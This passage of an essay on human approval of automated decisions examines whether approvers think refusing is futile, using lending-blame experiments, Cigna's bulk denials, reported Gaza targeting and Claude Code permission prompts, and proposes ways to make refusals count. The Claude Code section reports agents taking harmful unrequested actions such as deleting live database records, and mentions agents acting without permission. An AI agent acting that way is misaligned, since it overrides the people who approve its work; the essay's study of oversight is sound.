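Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, studied something closer to joint review. Across four experiments, 1,801 people read about a two-member bank team that processed loans. The team had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, and the story did not say which member was at fault. The human's partner was either an AI system or another employee. Participants rated the human's responsibility from 0 to 100, some as onlookers and others imagining that they were the human.

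| Experiment | Who judged | Human's responsibility with an AI partner | With a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | People imagining themselves in the team | 48 | 41 |
| Second, serious harm | Onlookers | About 65 | 51 |
| Second, minor harm | Onlookers | 65 | 54 |
| Third | People imagining themselves in the team | 59 | 48 |
| Fourth | People imagining themselves in the team | 56 | 45 |
| Fourth | Onlookers | 64 | 55 |

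Participants assigned more of the responsibility to the human every time the partner was an AI. In the second experiment, they also thought the AI had less autonomy than a human colleague, and this perception statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. They seem to have reasoned that the AI could only do what people had set it up to do, so the person must have had the discretion.

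The scale may exaggerate the effect. In most of the experiments, it ran from holding the human responsible to holding the partner responsible, so anyone who thought it silly to hold software responsible had to answer closer to the human end. Participants could not assign responsibility to the managers who bought the system or the company that built it. The experiments were also hypothetical, and Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their plans in advance. Feier and colleagues cite earlier research by Shank and others in which people placed less blame on humans who monitored an AI than on humans in all-human teams.

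None of the lending stories included a veto that the bank ignored. If onlookers blame the human because they assume she had discretion, learning that the bank ignored her refusals might make them more lenient. The insurer's reviewer would need some way to prove that refusals were ignored.

### Feeling less responsible than others think you are

Sharing a decision with a computer made Kirchkamp and Strobel's participants feel less responsible. If onlookers instead hold a person more responsible when her partner is a machine, an approver who feels this way may be surprised by how much they blame her.

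The evidence for such a mismatch is weaker than this suggests, because the onlookers were comparing an AI partner with a human one, and those participants felt much the same with either. In the lending experiments, people who imagined themselves in the team took on more responsibility when the partner was an AI, and onlookers also gave them more.

In the fourth experiment, onlookers rated the human's responsibility 8 points higher than people rated their own when the partner was an AI, and 10 points higher when the partner was human. So approvers may well underestimate how much others will blame them, but there is no sign that working with a machine makes this worse. The people judging themselves had only imagined the mistake, and real guilt might change their answers.

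### Operators who absorb the blame

Outside the laboratory, journalists, investigators and courts often assign the blame, and they may know little about how much control an operator had. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that they tend to blame the nearest human when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish compares it to the human operator, who absorbs the moral and legal blame and so protects the system and its reputation.

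One of her main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off water to the reactor's steam generators. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators believed there was too much water, so they switched off the emergency pumps that would have helped.

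The operators had made a serious mistake, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level. They had to infer it from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error. A presidential commission later described problems throughout the system, but wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

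Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often operators take the blame for others. But they suggest how it could happen to the reviewer. Anyone investigating the patient's infection will find her name on the decision to end his care, but may never learn that three of her earlier refusals had no effect, or that the payments system would have cut off the nurse on Friday anyway.

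Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, whose actions made the accident worse, she may have changed nothing by signing. But they misread the situation because of misleading instruments, whereas she understood the file and signed it anyway, so she would deserve some of the blame she gets. It would be unfair to blame only her and not the people who built a process in which her refusals had no effect.

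Even a reviewer who thinks only of herself therefore has a reason to refuse when refusing won't change the outcome. If she signs, she will have to persuade an investigator that her answer didn't matter, but if she refuses and the visits end anyway, the investigator will have to ask the insurer why.

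## Rubber-stamp review in practice

An investigator who finds the reviewer's name on the decision to end a patient's care may next check how often she approves the software's proposals. A 97% approval rate could mean that she is rubber-stamping them or that the software is usually right. If 3% of the proposals are mistakes and she refuses exactly those, she approves 97%. If 20% are mistakes and she catches only 15% of them, she still approves 97%, but 170 mistakes get through in every thousand files.

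An approval rate means little unless we also know how many of the proposals were bad, how long the reviewer spent on each, and what happened to the ones she refused. Organisations rarely publish all of this. The best-documented cases come from an American health insurer, the Israeli army and a company that makes an AI coding tool, but the documentation for all three is incomplete.

### Insurance denials signed in bulk

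Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, signed denials in batches, according to internal documents and former employees cited by ProPublica. Cigna called the system PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis." A computer compared each bill with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each illness. If the list didn't include the billed test or treatment for the patient's illness, the computer marked the claim for denial and sent it to a company doctor, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The doctors signed without opening the patient's file, and one of them said that fifty denials took about ten seconds.

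Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. At five minutes each, they would have taken her about five years of full-time work.

ProPublica doesn't report how often doctors declined to sign, or what happened to a claim when they did. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would then deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, saving about $2.4 million. Cigna could hardly have made such a precise estimate before any doctor had seen a claim unless it expected doctors to sign nearly all the denials.

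Patients could appeal after the doctor had signed the denial. Cigna estimated that 5% would, which would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials unchallenged. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test that had found a deficiency. Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although documenting one would have required a test. Van Terheyden then took the case to an independent reviewer, who decided in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

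His appeal succeeded outside the company after failing inside it, so a patient who gave up after the first answer would have been wrong to conclude that appeals were useless. Giving up might still have been sensible, because someone who put the chance of winning at one in ten would expect to gain only $35 from months of letters. The low appeal rate therefore can't show how many patients thought an appeal was futile.

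Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system existed to speed up payment of routine claims. It disputed that doctors denied claims without examining them, and pointed out that patients had already received the care before it reviewed the bill. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the system's development, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He also said the list covered care that Cigna had a right not to pay for. If he is right about the list, patients' policies may have allowed most of the denials, even though nobody checked them.

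### Reported target approvals in Gaza

In *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) reported six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of an AI system the army had used to mark suspected militants in Gaza. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was a man. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked people with little or no connection to a militant group.

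If that error rate applied to the whole list, the list contained about 3,700 mistakes. An officer who never erred in checking that a target was male would have caught any woman the system had marked, but could still have approved nearly every man it had wrongly linked to Hamas.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

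The dispute resumed in September 2026 over the film *NAZA*, named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, trained air force and legal officials take part in targeting decisions, and the air force sometimes diverted missiles already in flight when civilians appeared. In *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, Ben Kimon (2026) reported that the army denied letting AI select targets or ignoring the results of its strikes.

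The officers are anonymous, and Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their accounts. The army's 2024 reply mostly describes what its rules require, which is weak evidence of how long an officer spent on a file. The diverted missiles would be better evidence, because they would mean that somebody could stop an attack very late. But the person who diverts a missile is probably not the officer who approved the name, who may never hear about the diversion.

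Neither side appears to have published a refusal rate or traced what happened to the targets that officers turned down. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* relays interviews in which one officer claimed to have "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". This sounds like a belief that refusing would be futile, but it could equally mean that the officer thought the machine was right and needed no help, since the officer went on to say that it saved a lot of time.

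### Permission prompts in a coding tool

Claude Code is Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running software. By default, it originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported earlier in 2026 that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain the increase. The agent may have improved, users may have become less careful, or the company may have measured a different set of prompts.

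When Claude presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected it 39% of the time. People who expected the agent to ignore their objections would have little reason to reject so many plans, so it seems unlikely that these users generally believed refusing was futile. Their lower rejection rate for commands doesn't prove that they reviewed commands carelessly, since most commands are probably harmless and rejecting a plan often means asking for a different one.

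Anthropic tested how people respond to clearly dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode, a feature in which software reviews the agent's commands instead of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

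The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the decline, but testers who had seen 50 harmless prompts in a row also had a fairly good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. People who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

Most of the failure can't have come from tiredness during the session, because testers were already approving about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their own work, failed to recognise the danger, or cared little about what happened in a test environment. Programmers with their own files at stake might be more careful. (Anthropic used the study to justify replacing most prompts with its own software, so it had an interest in the result.)

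Manual approval also lets harm through in ordinary use. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had taken a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, but the 6.3% strongly suggests that people approved some bad proposals.

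Anthropic has published more about what happens after the software blocks an action than about what happens after a user refuses one. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the restriction. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software involves the user again. Since August 14, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode by default, so many users now see far fewer prompts.

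About a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either started a session this way or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. The 97% doesn't include these decisions. Someone might well turn the prompts off because they thought refusing was futile, because they trusted the agent completely, or because they were tired of being interrupted.

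### Four explanations for the same approval rate

A high approval rate has at least four possible causes. The proposals may be good, or the reviewer may trust the machine too much, be too tired to look, or think refusing is useless. The table shows what an auditor would expect if only one of these causes were present.

| Cause | Bad proposals planted among ordinary ones | Late in a long shift | After managers reverse several refusals | Once refusals become final |
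|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good proposals | She refuses most of the planted ones | No change | No change | No change |
| Automation bias | She approves them and thinks they are right | Little change | Little change, or more trust in the machine | No change |
| Fatigue | She approves them without reading them | More approvals | No change | Little change |
| Futility belief | She spots the mistake and approves anyway | No change | More approvals | More refusals |

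The clearest sign that a reviewer believes refusal is futile is that she noticed the mistake she approved, but most systems record only her decision. An auditor might find traces elsewhere, such as a note on an approved file pointing out an open wound, or a message asking a colleague whether anyone reads refusals. Review times also help a little, because a reviewer who still examines every file spends longer on each than one who has stopped reading, though she may approve just as many.

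Reversed refusals are harder to interpret. If a manager overrules the reviewer ten times, she may conclude that objecting doesn't work, or that the software was right and she was wrong. Either belief would make her approve more often. Making her refusals final would distinguish the two explanations, because she would start refusing again only if she still disagreed with the software.

The Cigna records rule out careful review, since nobody can assess a patient's claim in 1.2 seconds. The proposed denials could still have been accurate without anyone checking them. The records also suggest that the system didn't require the doctors to make a judgement, a cause missing from the table. Doctors could sign fifty denials at once without opening a file even if they weren't tired, trusting or discouraged. The records can't show whether some of them also thought refusing was futile.

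If the officers' accounts from Gaza are accurate, they knew the machine's error rate, so the quality of its proposals probably doesn't fully explain the approvals. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence research institute, attributes the reported short checks to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue. This is plausible, but total approvals and an average checking time can't show how much each factor contributed. Another officer said the machine "did it coldly" and that this made it easier, which suggests relief at leaving the decision to the machine as well as trust in its accuracy.

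Anthropic's study is the most informative because the company knew which commands were dangerous, so the quality of the proposals can't explain why testers approved those. The decline over a session fits fatigue or growing trust, and nothing in the study gave testers a reason to think a refusal would fail. None of these records therefore provides direct evidence that approvers believed refusing was futile, although that belief could have been present in all of them.

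Organisational psychologists call keeping a concern about work to oneself *employee silence*. They distinguish people who stay silent because they fear punishment from those who expect speaking up to change nothing. The same distinction matters for the insurer's reviewer if she signs against her judgement. The approval log doesn't record what she thought would happen to the patient or to her if she refused, but an anonymous survey could include a separate question about each.

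### When people can correct the machine and don't

Experiments can separate automation bias from futility belief by letting people overrule a machine and making sure their corrections count. In a study summarised in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 students to use short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done on a maths test. Participants could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers chose nearly identical estimates from the two sources and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average.

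Participants chose the model over the human source 66% of the time when they had to accept the estimate unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. They were less likely to adjust the model's estimate than the human's, even though the two estimates were almost the same. This is good evidence of automation bias, because the source was the main difference and nobody was going to undo the participants' corrections.

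Their changes made the final predictions less accurate, although the drop was not statistically significant when the estimate came from the model. More troubling for human approval, participants were less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and corrected them by less, whichever source they used. They had only short profiles, so they may have been unable to tell which estimates were badly wrong. The insurer's reviewer has the nurse's notes, so she could catch a large error that the software missed if she read them.

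The study also suggests how adding an approver could expose more patients to software's worst mistakes. An insurer may be more willing to use the software because a person can correct it, but that person may seldom catch those mistakes.

Explanations may make rubber-stamping worse. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes a field experiment by Lane and colleagues in which people screened new ideas with or without AI recommendations. Recommendations without reasons improved the screeners' decisions. When the same recommendations came with written reasons, screeners followed them more often but decided no better than people working without AI.

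If compliance rises and decisions don't improve, people must be following bad recommendations as well as good ones. The screeners were free to disagree, so the result bears on automation bias. An insurer whose software writes fluent explanations of why a patient no longer needs a nurse might see approvals rise and wrongly conclude that the software had improved.

Automation bias can also grow with experience, so it is hard to distinguish from fatigue by the trend alone. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes the author's own research, in which AI assistance that gave people direct answers was associated with greater reliance over time. People who had come to rely on it were then worse at spotting even obvious errors. A break would restore a tired reviewer's attention, but it probably wouldn't help much if the reviewer had learned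 to trust the software.

### How a reviewer comes to expect failure

A reviewer can conclude that refusing is useless without anyone telling her so. The charity experiment showed how much one failed refusal can change people's choices, and at work she may see only the failures. Suppose she refuses a hundred files in a year. Sixty of those patients keep their nurses, but nobody tells her. A manager reverses the other forty refusals and sends her an explanation each time. She may then think her veto never works, although it works 60% of the time.

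Even if she guesses that no news means success, she can't be sure, because the payment authorisation may have lapsed anyway.

Resubmission can also mislead a reviewer about her colleagues. If three reviewers refuse a file and a fourth signs it, the insurer's monthly report may count the file as one approval and show an approval rate of 100%. A reviewer who reads the report will think she is the only one with doubts. An auditor has to count every reviewer's answer to find the refusals.

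Throughput targets discourage reviewers from refusing. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. According to the interviews relayed by Arab News, several people used to discuss each target in Gaza and a legal adviser signed it off, but pressure to work faster grew after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. One officer recalled superiors shouting at them to "bring us more targets".

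An ordinary-looking target can put the insurer's reviewer under similar pressure. She takes twenty minutes to read a file, so she can get through 24 in an eight-hour day. Writing up a refusal takes another hour, as long as reading three files. If her manager expects twenty files a day, she can refuse one and still finish 21, but if she refuses two, she finishes only 18. Her manager has never mentioned refusals, but she can't make more than one a day and still meet the target, even when several patients have open wounds.

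This makes refusing harder, but it doesn't by itself change Δ or make her veto less effective. But a reviewer who signs a file because she has run out of time may find it more comfortable to think that refusing wouldn't have helped. Spatola argues that performance incentives and approval from superiors can make it rational for people to rely on a machine, while wearing down their ability to notice mistakes. If so, she may first tell herself that refusing is futile to excuse one hurried signature, and later come to believe it.

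A quota for the harmful action can also make a veto futile. The opinion article *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. The army's chief of staff said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. When told that the army did not have that many approved targets, he replied, "I don't care about targets." By November 10, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets.

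That account doesn't show that the officers approving targets heard the remark or worked to a quota. If they had, refusing one target might only have sent the bomb to another. The refusal would have spared the family in the first house but might not have changed how many people died that day.

An insurer creates the same problem if it requires its software to end nursing care for fifty patients a week. If the reviewer refuses to cut off a man with a broken hip, the software proposes somebody else, and fifty patients still lose their care. Her refusal changes who is harmed, though she may feel that it achieves nothing. It does much more good if the next patient has recovered than if he has an open wound.

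An approver may also doubt that an AI agent will follow their decision. Reports in 2026, some from Anthropic, of agents acting without permission give that doubt some basis.

Reluctant signatures can then lead to more proposals of the same kind. *Innovating with Generative AI* warns that a model trained on a panel's past decisions inherits the panel's biases, because those decisions are the only labels it has. If the insurer trains its software on reviewers' answers, a signature from someone who thought refusing was useless counts the same as one from someone who agreed. The next version learns to treat patients with open wounds as able to do without a nurse, so it proposes ending more of their visits, and the reviewer gets more proposals she wants to refuse.

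## Approval designs that let a refusal count

The insurer needs to make the reviewer's refusals take effect and make sure she knows that they do. If she doesn't know, she will keep signing decisions she thinks are wrong. If she believes her refusals take effect when they don't, she will refuse and the patients will lose their nurses anyway.

Sterz and colleagues set four separate conditions for effective oversight. An overseer needs the causal power to make a real difference to the risk she is there to reduce. She needs adequate knowledge, including what each possible intervention would do. She also needs self-control, meaning that she can choose any available action and carry it through, and intentions that fit the job. On their account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for dealing with the risk, and is an effective overseer if she also wants to deal with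 it. How much power is enough depends on the job. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, whereas somebody checking software that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking.

Suppose the insurer changes only the reviewer's screen, which now reads "Your decision is final". Payment authorisations still lapse as before. The screen now works as a placebo button, which gives the person pressing it a feeling of influence and does nothing else. It might well produce more refusals for a while, since Falk and colleagues' participants refused more often when they thought their choice could settle the outcome. But if the reviewer refuses a hundred more files at a cost of 50 each, she loses 5,000 and no patient gains anything. An auditor who sees the extra refusals may conclude that the safeguard has improved. When the reviewer learns that her refusals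 had no effect, she will have a good reason not to believe the insurer the next time, even if it has repaired the process by then.

Sterz and colleagues reject such pseudo-options as a form of oversight and distinguish them from real but unattractive options, such as halting a whole production line for fun. A refusal that takes an hour to write up is unattractive, and the insurer can fix that by shortening the form, but no change to the form will help if the refusal has no effect.

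### Making refusals hold

The simplest fix is to let nothing take effect until someone approves it. In the office where forty files ending patients' nurse visits arrive at noon and take effect at five, the reviewer has time to read fifteen. If she would refuse eight of the forty and reads them in random order, she will refuse an average of only three in time, even if writing up the refusals takes no time. If the visits instead continue until she approves ending them, all eight patients keep their nurses.

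The other thirty-two patients also keep their visits until the reviewer reaches their files, although some no longer need a nurse and other people are waiting for one. As the backlog grows, managers will be tempted to let reviewers sign files in batches, as Cigna's doctors did. Waiting is also the wrong default when doing nothing causes the harm, so the default should be whichever state is easier to correct later. In the drone study, rejecting every action let the drone crash. If the insurer's software proposed starting visits for someone just home from hospital, holding the proposal until Monday would leave that patient without care all weekend.

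Approval also has to be the only route to the outcome. The payments system could reject any end date that lacks an approval number, and the nursing agency could keep sending nurses until it receives one. Suppose the authorisation lapses after nine refusals in ten and, independently, a colleague signs the resubmitted file nine times in ten. A refusal then keeps the nurses in place only one time in a hundred (Δ = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). Closing either route raises Δ to 0.1, and closing both raises it to 1. An insurer that closed one route would still see most patients lose their nurses after a refusal, and if it gave up at that point, it would miss most of the benefit.

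A single route causes delays when the approver is ill, so she needs a deputy with the same powers. The route also needs exceptions, because visits should stop at once if the patient dies or goes back into hospital, but staff can misuse any exception to get around her. A software update can add new routes. An AI agent that can write its own commands may have more routes than anyone can list, so removing its permission to delete the customer database is safer than blocking each command that would delete it.

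Resubmission calls for a different rule, under which the insurer treats a refusal as settled until something relevant to the reviewer's reason changes. Δ can then stay close to 1 for as long as the wound is open. A new software version or an end date two days later should not reopen the file. The rule fails if the software writes a new assessment every night and staff count each one as a change.

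When refusals are binding, the reviewer's mistakes also stand. If the patient had recovered, he may receive weeks of visits he doesn't need. The insurer could therefore let a manager overrule the reviewer in writing, with the manager's name replacing hers on the decision. If managers overrule one refusal in five, Δ falls to 0.8, but both the reviewer and an investigator can see why.

An approver needs time before execution even if the system obeys every refusal, because she can't refuse a file she hasn't read. Sterz and colleagues point out that a few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and a split second may be too short even to press the button. In the grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. They often tried to check everything, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

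Extending the deadline won't help an office with too few reviewers. If the software proposes ending care for 500 patients a month, one reviewer needs about 21 eight-hour days to read the files at 20 minutes each. If she refuses 100 of them and spends an hour writing up each refusal, she needs another 12.5 days. The insurer has to hire a second reviewer, shorten the write-up, or send her fewer files.

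Sterz and colleagues describe a method for choosing which cases to send to a person. A machine proposes a set of answers that has a known minimum chance of including the right one. If the set has one answer, the machine acts alone, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, people chose more accurately when limited to such a set. But software that doesn't account for open wounds could assign high confidence to one answer for a patient who has one, and his file would then never reach the reviewer.

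With several reviewers, the voting rule determines how much one reviewer's refusal can affect the outcome. A reviewer's Δ is 0.01 when any one of three approvals is enough, and 0.81 when all three are required. The stricter rule also blocks more sound decisions. These figures assume that each reviewer independently refuses 30% of mistaken decisions and 5% of sound ones.

| Rule | Mistaken decisions stopped | Sound decisions blocked |
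|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides alone | 30% | 5% |
| Three reviewers, any one approval is enough | 3% | 0.01% |
| Three reviewers, two must approve | 22% | 0.7% |
| Three reviewers, all must approve | 66% | 14% |

Three reviewers stop fewer mistakes than one under either of the looser rules, so adding reviewers without changing the rule makes patients less safe. Requiring all three to approve helps only if each keeps checking carefully. If relying on one another lowers each reviewer's catch rate from 30% to below about 11%, the three together stop fewer mistakes than one careful reviewer would. In Cymek and colleagues' study, inspectors' performance fell far less than that when they worked with a robot. The EU's AI Act has a similar approval rule for remote biometric identification, under which at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

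### Letting the approver know that refusals hold

Once refusals work, the insurer can tell the reviewer so, and can first tell her that the decision is hers. "You decide this case, and the visits continue unless you end them" gives her little reason to assume that somebody else will object. In Darley and Latané's experiment, students who heard a seizure over an intercom were much more likely to go for help when they thought nobody else could hear it. The effect is probably smaller in an office, where the situation is less ambiguous. The experts in Faas and colleagues' workshops also asked for clear roles and responsibilities.

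Naming one person as the decider puts both the responsibility and the blame on her, which is unfair unless she has as much power as responsibility. If three people must approve, the insurer should tell each of them that one refusal is enough to keep the nurse coming.

The reviewer could also read the nurse's notes and record her own judgement ("continue", "end" or "unsure") before she sees the software's proposed date. Sterz and colleagues explain that a machine's output can act as an anchor, drawing attention to whatever in the file agrees with it. For example, a judge who has seen a high risk score becomes more likely to think the defendant will reoffend. Making people think about a case first seems to partly reduce this effect, though they like the system less.

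Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, also considers this approach promising, but neither work gives a figure for how much it helps. Green has better evidence for the problem. In simulated court decisions, judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight relative to other considerations when they had an algorithm's risk assessment. People often don't notice that their reasoning has changed.

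Recording a reviewer's first judgement also helps the insurer. If she writes "continue" and then approves ending the visits two minutes later, an auditor can ask whether the software persuaded her or she gave up. The record would be worthless if reviewers learned to enter "unsure" every time to avoid being questioned.

She also needs to learn what her refusals did. A useful report would list every patient whose file she refused and show whether the nurse was still visiting thirty days later and, if not, what ended the visits. It should include the refusals that held, which the office might otherwise never mention. Suppose she thinks there is only a 5% chance that the repair is real, and she expects nine in ten refusals to hold if it is and one in ten if it isn't. After seeing three hold in a row, she should be about 97% confident that the repair is real.

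A reviewer who has stopped refusing won't see any refusals hold, so the insurer could show her what happened to her colleagues' refusals, or ask her to refuse the next few files she disagrees with and follow them closely. The charity experiment suggests that the insurer should wait to share such reports until most refusals hold. Nobody in that experiment received good news about a repaired process, so it is less certain how quickly confidence returns than how quickly it disappears. A report that included only successful refusals would give the reviewer false assurance that her own would count.

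Protecting people who refuse reduces the burden of refusing without changing Δ. The insurer could cut the write-up to ten minutes, count a refused file as finished work, and stop the manager who sets the daily target from overruling refusals. If these changes reduce the approver's burden from 50 to 10, refusing is worthwhile on results alone when Δ is above 0.001, rather than above 0.005.

Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who expect to explain their decisions may pay more attention, but that someone who must file a report after each override may avoid overriding when she thinks she can't justify it well. Green mentions agencies that require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override, and wants researchers to test whether this works. Such a rule seems likely to discourage refusals, because approving requires no written reasons or supervisor. Asking for a one-sentence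 explanation of either decision would be more even-handed. Making refusals too easy is also risky. Sterz and colleagues note that people in badly designed jobs sometimes override a system just to feel needed.

Seeded test cases check whether the approver would notice a bad proposal. Airport security uses them in X-ray screening. The machine adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag and notifies the screener afterward that it was a test. The insurer could add an invented patient who plainly still needs a nurse. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in a similar way to measure how well people caught them. It did not test whether regular testing would have made people better at catching them, but Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people trained on a system's errors later became better at spotting them.

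A few tests give only a rough measure of one reviewer's accuracy. If she catches 15 of 20 test files, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%, so ranking her below a colleague who caught 17 would be unfair. Frequent tests give better measurements, but they take time from real patients. They can also let an uneasy reviewer hope that the file in front of her is only a test, much as a member of a firing squad can hope his rifle holds a blank. If only one file in fifty is a test, she has little reason for that hope, and the insurer can tell her so.

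Tests of this kind examine only the reviewer. The insurer could test the process by creating a record for an invented patient in the payments system, refusing to end his care, and checking whether his authorisation still lapses on the predicted date. This takes minutes to set up and could have spared the reviewer a year of discouragement.

### Auditing what happens after a refusal

An audit should start with refused files but follow the patients rather than the files, because a file's number may change when the software resubmits it, and a payment authorisation can lapse without any change to the file. The auditor chooses a period in advance, such as thirty days, and counts every patient whose visits ended within it, however they ended. She counts separately those whose visits ended after a relevant change, such as a wound healing, because in those cases the refusal kept the visits going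 until circumstances changed. She then does the same for approved files.

Suppose that visits ended with nothing relevant having changed for 93 of 100 patients after a refusal and for 392 of 400 patients (98%) after an approval. The estimated Δ is 0.98 − 0.93 = 0.05. The comparison with approvals matters because a low failure rate can be misleading by itself. If visits ended after only 10% of refusals, the veto would seem to work well, but if they also ended after only 10% of approvals, the reviewer's answer would make no difference.

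The review system's log might show a very different result. If managers had openly overruled five of the hundred refusals, the log would show that 95% of vetoes held, because resubmitted files would appear as new cases and lapsed authorisations would not appear at all.

The two groups of patients may also differ. Reviewers refuse the files of sicker people, who may keep their visits for other reasons, such as a family doctor who complains. Assigning files to reviewers at random can avoid this problem. For example, a strict reviewer might refuse 20% of her files and a lenient one 5%, with each receiving a thousand files at random. If the visits end for 80% of the strict reviewer's patients and 93.5% of the lenient one's, then refusing an extra 15% of files has saved the visits of an extra 13.5% of patients, so Δ is about 0.9. Allowing only for chance, the true figure could be anywhere from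 about 0.7 to 1. The method also assumes that the reviewers affect patients only through their answers, which would be false if one of them also phoned the payments office.

If an auditor follows fifty refusals and all of them hold, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. Following refusals for only thirty days will miss any file that somebody resubmits later, but a much longer period will include so many patients who have recovered that the comparison means little. The auditor should also count how many people lose care overall, because if the software has a quota, each successful refusal may only move the loss to another patient.

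The same method would work for an AI agent that writes software. When a user refuses permission to delete a file, the auditor should check an hour later whether the file is still intact. Searching the log for the refused command would miss an agent that had overwritten the file by some other means.

### The insurer's office before and after

The reviewer's office can combine these measures. Before the redesign, the visits end on the predicted date unless she objects, the payments system runs regardless of her answer, and the software sends refused files to whoever is free. Afterward, the visits continue until she approves ending them, the payments system requires her approval number, and a refusal stands until something relevant changes or a named manager overrules it. The table shows invented audit results for a hundred refusals under each design, thirty days after the refusal.

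| What happened after she refused | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The payment authorisation lapsed | 50 | 2 |
| A colleague signed the resubmitted file | 38 | 0 |
| A manager overruled her openly | 5 | 6 |
| Visits ended after something relevant had changed | 4 | 22 |
| The nurse was still visiting | 3 | 70 |
| Estimated Δ | 0.05 | 0.90 |

With a harm of 10,000, refusing was worth 500 before the redesign and is worth 9,000 after it. She should have refused in the old office too, since refusing cost her only 50, but that would have been hard to keep up when three refusals in a row would fail about 80% of the time. In the new office, three in a row would fail about once in two thousand times, so she could reasonably take it as a sign that something had broken. The two remaining lapses might come from a hospital discharge system that nobody had thought to include.

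The new office is slower. If each of the 400 patients whose files she approves receives two days of unneeded visits while waiting, at 50 a day, the delay costs 40,000. Each mistaken refusal that now takes effect wastes another 500. Leaving aside the second reviewer's salary, the redesign still does more good than harm if at least ten of her hundred refusals are right. If fewer are right, it does more harm than good, because the insurer has strengthened the veto of a reviewer who uses it badly. Δ measures only how much power the reviewer has, so an auditor should ask an independent nurse to judge a sample of the refused files.

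### What European and British law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act says that people must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to Sterz and colleagues, the overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. She must also be able to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

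These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The rules were delayed partly because Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for technical standards companies could follow. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. Whether software for ending home nursing counts as high-risk would depend on who uses it and for what.

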